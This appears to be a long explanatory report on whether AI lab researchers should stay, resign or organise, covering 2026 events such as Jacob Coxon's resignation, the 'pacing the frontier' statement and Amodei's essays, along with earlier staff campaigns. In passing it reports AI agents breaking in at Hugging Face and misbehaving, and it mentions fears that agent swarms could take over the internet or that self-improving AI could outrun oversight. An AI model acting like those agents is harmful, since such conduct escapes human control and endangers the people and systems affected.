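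Being replaceable can reduce a researcher's effect without eliminating it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose her first year of work would bring a dangerous model forward by 10 days. If she turns the job down, the company will hire a man who would bring it forward by 8 days in a full year, but finding him takes three months, so he manages only 6 days in that year. Taking the job therefore brings the model forward by 4 days, 2 because she is better at the job than he is and 2 because the company doesn't have to wait.

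The argument cuts the estimate of her contribution by more than half, to 4 days, but even that may matter a lot. If each day of delay would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, her decision adds 4 in 100,000 to the risk. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 320,000 expected deaths. The estimate would change if the new man came from another lab, because that lab would then have a vacancy.

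A researcher who argues that someone else would do her capabilities work anyway has to count her good work in the same way. If somebody else would have done her safety research 90% as well, she can take credit only for the remaining tenth and any time saved. The case for joining a lab to work on safety is therefore strongest for people with unusual skills or courage. The same skills make a capabilities researcher harder to replace, which increases the harm she adds.

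Salaries are a rough measure of how hard employees are to replace. A reader of Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, which the company probably wouldn't pay if good substitutes were easy to find. But employees may be getting easier to replace. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains Anthropic's base models, wrote in July that the models do more of the work every month. As that continues, one researcher's departure will slow the company less, and a threat to leave will have less influence.

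The argument also works only for one person at a time. A company that could easily replace any one of its hundred best researchers couldn't replace all of them in the same month. Ellen makes this point about the AI safety community, which could collectively discourage people from joining labs even if no single refusal made much difference.

### Can the benefits justify the risk?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Curing disease is the most appealing reason for building AI and the easiest to test with arithmetic.

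About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would be worth it if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, the hope of curing diseases is a reason to slow down.

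Carlsmith similarly thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the present risk, and that even an entirely selfish person should probably prefer to wait at least a few years. The benefits are a better argument against an indefinite ban, because deaths that AI might prevent would continue every year while the gains in safety might shrink. The benefits also count for more if a delay at one company only lets another go ahead, which is why so many staff say governments must act.

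### Can only governments slow everyone down?

The July statement says that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Chan said competition law makes it harder for companies to coordinate. According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that lab chiefs are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally don't believe it is possible.

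Amodei's essay is the most developed version of this view. He says two things persuaded him that AI companies must slow down. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

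1. Each frontier company gives embedded outside evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

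Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. So a company can do some useful things alone, even if it can't slow the whole field. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in July that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Governments can also move quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order restricted who could use the models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. But in the institute's survey, which closed two days before the order, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

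However, one company's inability to slow everyone else doesn't show that it should carry on at full speed. That conclusion follows only if a pause would also achieve nothing or let a worse company win. Carlsmith thinks some competitors would push ahead whatever Anthropic or anyone else did. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, is less sure. In an interview that a reader quotes under Carlsmith's post, he said a pause might convince the world that the danger was real, or people might laugh and continue the race. Predicting how others would respond to a pause means guessing about politics, and someone with a good job at a lab could easily guess in favour of staying.

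### Which reasons pass the tests for rationalisation?

The tests for rationalisation concern how researchers handle their reasons. They include whether researchers said in advance what would change their minds, whether people without the same incentive agree, and whether the reason affects how the researchers work.

| Reason | In its favour | Against it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is low | Many outsiders with nothing to gain agree | Marks says the most senior insiders are the most worried | Passes for those who have looked into why |
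| A less careful rival would win | Amodei called for slowing when he thought the danger had grown | Staff at almost any lab can say it about some competitor | Mixed |
| Safety work needs the best models | It determines which job a person does, and some outside advisers accept it | Few people name a result that would make them leave | Mostly passes |
| Someone else would do my job | Some people who argue this way also want to raise concerns from inside | By itself, it gives no reason to do anything differently | Fails unless the person does raise them |
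| AI will cure diseases | Amodei accepts some delay in spite of it | It supports full speed only if a delay would barely reduce the risk | Passes as a reason to build AI, fails as a reason to hurry |
| Only governments can slow everyone | The signatories publicly asked a government to act | Signing was fairly safe, because several labs' leaders signed too | Mostly passes |

Carlsmith is clearer than most about what would make him leave. Before he started at Anthropic, he wrote that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted. He also wrote that if he came to think joining was a mistake, he would say so and leave. He is vague on the larger question of when Anthropic should drop out of the race. He says that time may come, but doesn't say how anyone would recognise it.

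Karnofsky comes closer to saying when he would stop. He said he wouldn't want to be part of building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of trying to. He declined to draw a line for cases where nobody can tell what the AI's goals are, though researchers may spend years in that situation. The Hugging Face incident wouldn't have met his condition, because the agents behaved badly but weren't capable of unlimited harm.

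Money makes these judgements harder to trust. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic for now, partly to donate more and partly for his own security and his family. He plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions and that his friends and the status of his job probably biased him more. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The reader is right that introspection can't settle this, though the employee may well be right that friendship influences him more than his shares do.

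The blogger Lovkush met a capability researcher from Anthropic at a party. By Lovkush's account, the researcher defended the company by saying that customers pay for its products, and dismissed publishing personal red lines as a box-ticking exercise. The researcher seemed to accept that a regular conversation about whether to stay would be useful, but left without exchanging contact details. When asked whether AI could cause human extinction within 40 years, the researcher said, "Yes, of course." Lovkush thinks the researcher was avoiding the question of whether to stay. That's plausible, but Lovkush's memory was shaky, and people have other reasons not to debate their careers with a stranger at a party.

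Hubinger and Marks clearly want to know how bad things are, and they published conclusions that embarrassed their employer. Their reasons also shape their work, since both do safety research. But neither man said in his September post what would make him leave. Without such a condition, it will be hard for anyone, including them, to tell in a year whether they are staying for the same reasons.

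## What happens when AI researchers resign in protest?

Hubinger and Marks stayed, but several other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have left over their concerns, so we can look at what they lost by leaving and what the companies did afterward.

### What leaving costs

AI labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually over several years. Someone who leaves keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Suppose a company grants a researcher $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and the shares triple in value in the first year. At the end of that year, she owns shares worth $1.5 million and would lose $4.5 million by leaving. Leaving therefore costs more as the company succeeds, which may also be when a worried researcher has the most reason to go.

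Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose all their vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, who reported this in Vox on 17 May, wrote that they also had to agree not to reveal the promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the threat. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take the equity back. Within a week of her first story, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would release most of them from the promise.

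The threat could work even if OpenAI never meant to carry it out, because the people leaving couldn't know that. It also makes it hard to tell whether former employees who had said nothing were content or were protecting their savings. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said the company would stop using them.

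Confidentiality agreements are still normal at AI labs. They allow a former employee to say that a company is reckless, but not to publish the internal test result that convinced her. Resignation statements therefore tend to contain strong opinions and few facts that outsiders can check.

Foreign researchers who resign may also have to leave the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or go home. The employers most eager to sponsor an AI researcher are probably other AI companies.

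A researcher who leaves also loses access to unreleased models and to the meetings where managers discuss them. Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why. AI researchers can usually explain their reasons in public, so resigning can also be a way to voice their objections, but they get their former colleagues' full attention only once.

### The exit that created a competitor

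Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until the end of 2020. In 2021 he and six others from OpenAI founded Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take some people you trust and pursue your own.

The founders gave up senior jobs at OpenAI, but they took their skills with them and now own stakes in a much more valuable company than the one they left. OpenAI continued without them. Their departure may have slowed it for a while, because some of them had worked on its GPT-3 language model, but nobody has shown by how much.

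At first Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI about releasing models. It said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots first, according to a New York Times report by Kevin Roose. The presence of rivals seems to have made OpenAI hurry. Anthropic began selling access to Claude in March 2023, after less than a year of restraint.

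Anthropic's founders hoped that a careful competitor would make other AI companies more careful, and some evidence suggests it did. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But the British government was also pressing the companies for such policies before a summit that November, so Anthropic wasn't solely responsible.

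On his personal site, Dubach argues that Anthropic has since become the most aggressive company in scaling up its models and the most likely to build the dangerous thing it warns about. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks Anthropic is winning the race. The exit added a strong competitor at the frontier, but its overall effect on the industry's safety is much less clear. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the exit would have made the industry safer only if the newcomer had built up a large lead or cared little about losing.

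### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. He refused to sign the exit agreement, and estimated that the shares he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. In May, OpenAI made a promise that meant he could probably keep them, but he didn't know that when he refused. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

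His refusal drew attention to the exit terms, and the reporting that followed made OpenAI change them. The evidence for this link is unusually good because Altman was responding directly to that reporting when he promised to leave vested equity alone. On the scale of effects, this counts as changing the terms, but only for people leaving, and OpenAI continued to work on more capable models.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, promising it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI, though Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that Sutskever left amid disputes over how much priority safety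 should get. Leike criticized the company more directly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling for computing power.

Leike's complaint about computing power was specific enough to check. Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to delivering the promised 20%. But by then OpenAI had dissolved the team and spread its remaining members across other groups.

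On 28 May OpenAI announced a new board safety committee, with Altman as a member. The timing suggests that OpenAI had heard Leike's objection and was partly responding to the resignations. But OpenAI also said it had begun training its next major model, which would have been a reason to set up the committee anyway. On the same day, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

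Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for highly capable AI, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI disbanded his team, as it had disbanded Jan Leike's after Leike resigned that May. Both teams studied dangers that their colleagues had less time to think about.

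### February 2026

Two more researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026 over quite different complaints, though *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presents that week's departures as a case of safety researchers quitting.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February. In a public letter he wrote that "the world is in peril" from connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and said he planned to study poetry. He didn't ask Anthropic to do anything in particular.

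Later that month Anthropic dropped one of its own safety rules, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* calls a core safety commitment. Sharma had already left and had no part in the discussion. If he had stayed, he would have been well placed to argue against the change, though he might have agreed with it or lost the argument.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, leaving on the day it began testing them. In a guest essay for The New York Times, she wrote that she feared advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people had confided to its chatbot, and she suggested other ways to fund the service. OpenAI continued with the advertisements. Her case is a useful comparison because her request was modest and clear, but the company still had a strong financial reason to ignore it.

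### Jacob Coxon

Unlike Leike and Sharma, who had left safety work, Coxon resigned from capability work. He did pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague, Will DePue, said that Coxon was "building the brain" and that other people then taught it how to behave.

*Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article that retells a Wall Street Journal profile, says Coxon had known about the danger of AI for years, having come across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, traded commodities and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for people new to the field. When members of OpenAI's safety team began leaving, he noticed but wasn't alarmed at first, because he assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down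 if they had to.

In May 2026 Coxon moved to Anthropic, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks. Then both companies disclosed break-ins by their models, and in late August METR published an investigation showing that the break-in at Hugging Face was worse than people had understood. Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses and briefly considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

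Kokotajlo, a former colleague of Coxon's at OpenAI, urged him towards resigning during a walk through the Berkeley campus. If the 2024 resignations influenced Coxon, they may have done so more through this friendship than through anything Leike or Kokotajlo wrote when they left.

Nolan says he posted on Monday, but Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, correctly says Tuesday. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one of his posts, timestamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September. The timestamp is in universal time, so he posted it just after 5 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco.

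Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to build superintelligence. If he is right, teaching researchers about the danger might help at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic.

He suggested stronger measures than any the companies were offering. In posts quoted in the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and that a private company shouldn't be deciding in its own Slack channels to start the final stage of AI development.

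He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to eventually make it "cut corners". He also thought that exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He rejects Axios' description of him as a whistleblower, saying he only repeated in public what researchers already say in private. His account is therefore good evidence of what his colleagues believed, but weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave.

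Coxon's finances and his decision to leave the industry make it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay six before any of their shares vest. (Coxon's own account and the Wall Street Journal profile give May as his start date, though Paddo cites a report that he joined only in July.) He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI and could in theory profit if Anthropic lost ground to it, but he criticised both companies, and a ban on improving models would probably make those shares less valuable. He also gave up his career by leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

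### Who listened, and why

Coxon posted from an account with fewer than a hundred followers, but his first post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune, and 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo. By comparison, Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million.

Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread because people still working at the labs confirmed it. Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, and Marks followed with a similar warning. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers and that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace "frankly terrifying". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for "extreme caution".

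Joe Benton, who had been on Britain's mathematical olympiad team with Coxon, called his account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg and paddo both describe Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but according to the Wall Street Journal profile, he had left the company's safety team in August with a warning of his own. If the profile is right, he wasn't risking his job by backing the account.

Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up all his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once the company's shares were on sale. That is a fair question, but Thomas didn't have that choice, since giving up his shares wouldn't by itself make anyone safer.

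Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. Americans had turned against data centres in early 2026, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections. Lichtenberg also points out that posts, true or not, can spread because others are already sharing them. The launch was planned as well as lucky. Paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and that three AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes.

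These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell how much each one matters by comparing one very popular post with a few less popular ones. But Leike was more senior than Coxon and made a similar complaint, so the message and the speaker's rank can't explain most of the difference in popularity.

Anthropic gave CBS a statement about the strength of its safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called talk of armageddon irresponsible.

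Politicians reacted quickly too. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. President Trump said that a capable president was enough of a guardrail, and China dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

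### Did his exit move policy?

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call to slow AI progress. It is tempting to conclude that the resignation produced the essay, but the sequence of events began months earlier:

- 5 June: Anthropic calls for leading labs to coordinate a slowdown, though The Next Web notes that it doesn't offer to pause alone.
- July: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, and lab employees sign the statement on pacing.
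- August: OpenAI and Anthropic take steps to pause training. METR publishes its investigation on 26 August, and two days later OpenAI starts training a stronger model.
- 8 September: Coxon resigns.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, presents it to French readers the same day.
- 13 September: Amodei tells CNN that he mostly agrees with Coxon.

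Several facts count against a causal link. Amodei writes that he changed his mind "over the last few months", and both causes he names, faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, came before Coxon's posts. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July statement. Anthropic had already called in June for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. In his essay, Amodei also commits the company to embedding outside evaluators. Agreeing on that involves lawyers, security staff and the evaluators themselves, and would normally take more than four days.

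On the other side, Anthropic had asked in June only for the option of slowing down, while Amodei's September essay said that companies must slow down. Coxon's posts were also the biggest story about Anthropic that week, and senior staff were publicly agreeing with them. Amodei had good reason to answer quickly, especially with Anthropic about to sell shares to the public. He could plausibly have written most of the essay before 8 September, then published it sooner or made it stronger because of Coxon, but this is a guess. A draft from August would show that Coxon didn't cause the essay, and a message from Amodei about bringing its publication forward would show that Coxon affected the timing.

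Coxon didn't get the temporary ban on improving models that he had suggested. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". This is fair about Coxon's main demand, but too harsh if it applies to Amodei's whole essay, because the commitment to outside evaluators was new. Coxon's resignation counts as "heard" on the scale of effects.

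The evidence that Coxon influenced politicians is no stronger. Sanders was drafting his bill before the posts appeared, according to paddo. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI by 29 September, and that six companies had signed an accord with the White House by 13 October. Coxon may have made both easier by drawing attention to the danger. But the break-ins, the July statement and the coming elections also gave governments and companies reasons to act, and the order of events doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

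Amodei later moved a little closer to Coxon's position. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises one of them as a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Coxon had warned about this process, but so had Anthropic in June.

### Do exits remove the most cautious staff?

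Hirschman worried that the people who care most leave first, and that the organisation then hears fewer complaints. OpenAI in 2024 looks like an example. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people there who had been working on the safety of highly capable AI. He was counting from outside and had already lost faith in the company, so the figures are rough. They also don't show whether those who left were more cautious than those who stayed, though the departures of Leike and Brundage suggest that some were.

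Some cautious researchers moved to another lab. Leike joined Anthropic, and SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks tech careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Pay and reputation could explain much of that. But if safety was part of the attraction, the moves would have made Anthropic's staff more cautious and OpenAI's less so. That would increase the overall risk if the least careful lab is the one most likely to cause a disaster.

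The more recent departures are harder to interpret. Alex Turner, who worked at Google DeepMind on how to stop AI from killing everyone, left in June 2026. Like Sharma and Benton, he had done safety work, and replacing any of them with someone less worried could weaken a company's ability to notice danger. Coxon, by contrast, worked on pretraining, so his departure took a worried person away from making models more capable. DePue described him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers did. If Wang is right that Coxon's views are common, many equally worried people remain.

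To test Hirschman's worry properly, a lab would need to survey its staff anonymously about how dangerous they think the work is, then check whether the most worried were more likely to leave over the next year. A list of well-known resignations isn't enough, because it omits people who left quietly or stayed.

Coxon's case gives one reason to doubt that an exit always reduces voice. After he left, more of his former colleagues objected in public, at least for a few days. Asch found that people made more errors after an ally left the room, but Coxon's colleagues could still hear from him and see that many others agreed. However, it is easier to post in support of a man whom millions are already reading about than to oppose a manager over a particular model, and a week of posts doesn't show how many colleagues went on to oppose their managers.

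## What happens when staff stay and organise?

Most of the colleagues who backed Coxon in September 2026 posted as individuals. Staff at AI companies have also acted as a group, and sometimes won quickly. In 2018 Google staff got the company out of a Pentagon project, and in 2023 OpenAI staff reversed a board decision in less than a week. But nobody has yet shown that a staff campaign slowed the training of a model.

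### Where the bargaining power comes from

Labs need highly specialised researchers to improve their models, and the best are very scarce. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such researchers.

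A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much bargaining power organised staff could have. Suppose a company would lose $50 million if a researcher left, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she will leave over a disputed policy. It should be willing to give up about $5 million to settle the dispute. If 200 such researchers share her objection, the figure rises to $1 billion, and probably higher, because the company couldn't replace them all at once. That is enough to win a change in lobbying, but it may not be enough to delay a model that the company expects to earn several billion dollars.

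A researcher's threat to leave is believable because a rival would probably hire her, and the rival would then gain part of what her company loses. But if she leaves, she may do the same work elsewhere. Her leverage can therefore change one company's behaviour more easily than it can slow the whole field.

AI may weaken employees' leverage as it takes over more of the research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects lab employees to lose leverage over time and urges them to organise while they still have it.

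Staff leverage may not decline steadily, though. A researcher who directs a hundred AI agents gets more done than she did alone, so for a while the company loses more if she leaves. Her leverage falls once a less skilled person, or another model, can direct the agents as well as she can. We can't tell from the 80% figure how close that is, because writing code is only part of research. People who mostly write code will probably lose their leverage first, and a smaller, more senior group would still have it.

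### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. After the contract became widely known in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter in which they told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

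Gizmodo reported at the time that Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is unusually good evidence because a decision-maker gave the backlash as her reason. It included press coverage and protests from outside academics, but employees had started much of it.

A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, Google promised not to develop technology designed to cause harm, explicitly including weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. That October Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

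The campaign ended Google's part in Maven and changed the terms of its other military work, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the removal with a version of the race argument, saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

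Google's staff were in a weaker position by then. The company had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people over sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end military contracts, with no visible result. The pledge was also easy to withdraw because Google had made it alone and nobody outside could enforce it.

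### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. By 20 November most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that included only one of the directors who had removed him.

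The OpenAI staff letter has had a larger effect than any other staff letter in AI, and its signatories wanted the company to carry on as before. They may not have been overruling a safety decision, since OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review for the company said the board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. But OpenAI had set up its board to put its mission ahead of investors, and the staff showed that the directors couldn't use their strongest power, dismissal, against a popular chief executive.

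The employees had several motives. Many admired Altman and thought the board had explained itself badly. They also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, said in 2024 that staff had heard the company would collapse without Altman, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

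Researchers who wanted to slow a company down would find it hard to repeat what OpenAI staff achieved with their 2023 letter. The signatories had the support of investors and Microsoft, and they needed to persuade only four directors. Microsoft was also ready to employ them all to continue the same work, but no company has a commercial reason to hire 700 researchers to do less of it.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

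In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing both uses (reprinted in Lee, 2026). *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* (Silberling, 2026) reports over 300 signatories from Google and over 60 from OpenAI as the deadline approached on 27 February. The total later reached almost a thousand.

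The signatories thought the department was playing the companies off against each other, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Google and OpenAI might each refuse the department's terms if they were sure the other would too, but agree if they were unsure, for fear of losing the business to a competitor. A public list of names from both companies gives each some evidence that the other's managers would face resistance from their own staff, though it can't guarantee that those managers will refuse.

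The labs didn't refuse together. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on the evening of the deadline OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Altman had told staff the day before that he shared Anthropic's limits, and he said the agreement included them. Critics thought its wording left gaps. Within days Altman tightened the clause on surveillance and admitted that the company had rushed.

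The letter counts as heard. Staff pressure may have helped tighten OpenAI's contract, but Altman was also facing angry customers, and he had already taken his position on the two limits before most people signed. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, so staff may have had more influence in private than the letter had in public.

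### A petition that the bosses signed

The July statement on pacing is the largest joint appeal by staff of rival AI companies. Its signatories asked only that the US support an international effort to develop pacing tools. According to experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, these tools would include ways to check that every company was slowing down. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down at the time.

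The statement had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total passed 1,200 the next day, and by 4 August it was above 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). The organisers had therefore collected most of the names before they went public. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026).

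The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the first evening. Mowshowitz reprints his figures.

| Company | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff totals are unreliable because LinkedIn counts people who say they work somewhere, which can include people who have left and miss those without a profile. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that figure must be for DeepMind. But *Pacing the Frontier* lists many signatories only as working at Google, so some of the 199 may not work at DeepMind.

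The totals also include salespeople and lawyers, who have much less leverage than scarce researchers do. If OpenAI had 2,000 technical staff (an invented figure) and all 350 signatories were among them, 17.5% of them would have signed. Even that is far below the 90% or more who signed in support of Altman in 2023. People who didn't sign in July may have disagreed with the statement, been on holiday or never seen it.

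The names are more impressive than the percentages, and include Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google. Mowshowitz noticed one large gap, Elon Musk's xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Staff were therefore helping their employers to lobby the government, rather than confronting them as Google's staff had done in 2018. A company could endorse the whole statement and still keep training at full speed.

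Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He was glad that the statement existed but thought it badly understated the danger. The signatories begin by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares imagined engineers writing this about a bridge that some of them thought had a 90% chance of collapsing. He also objected to the references to security measures and oversight, because he doesn't think either would hold back a self-improving machine. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

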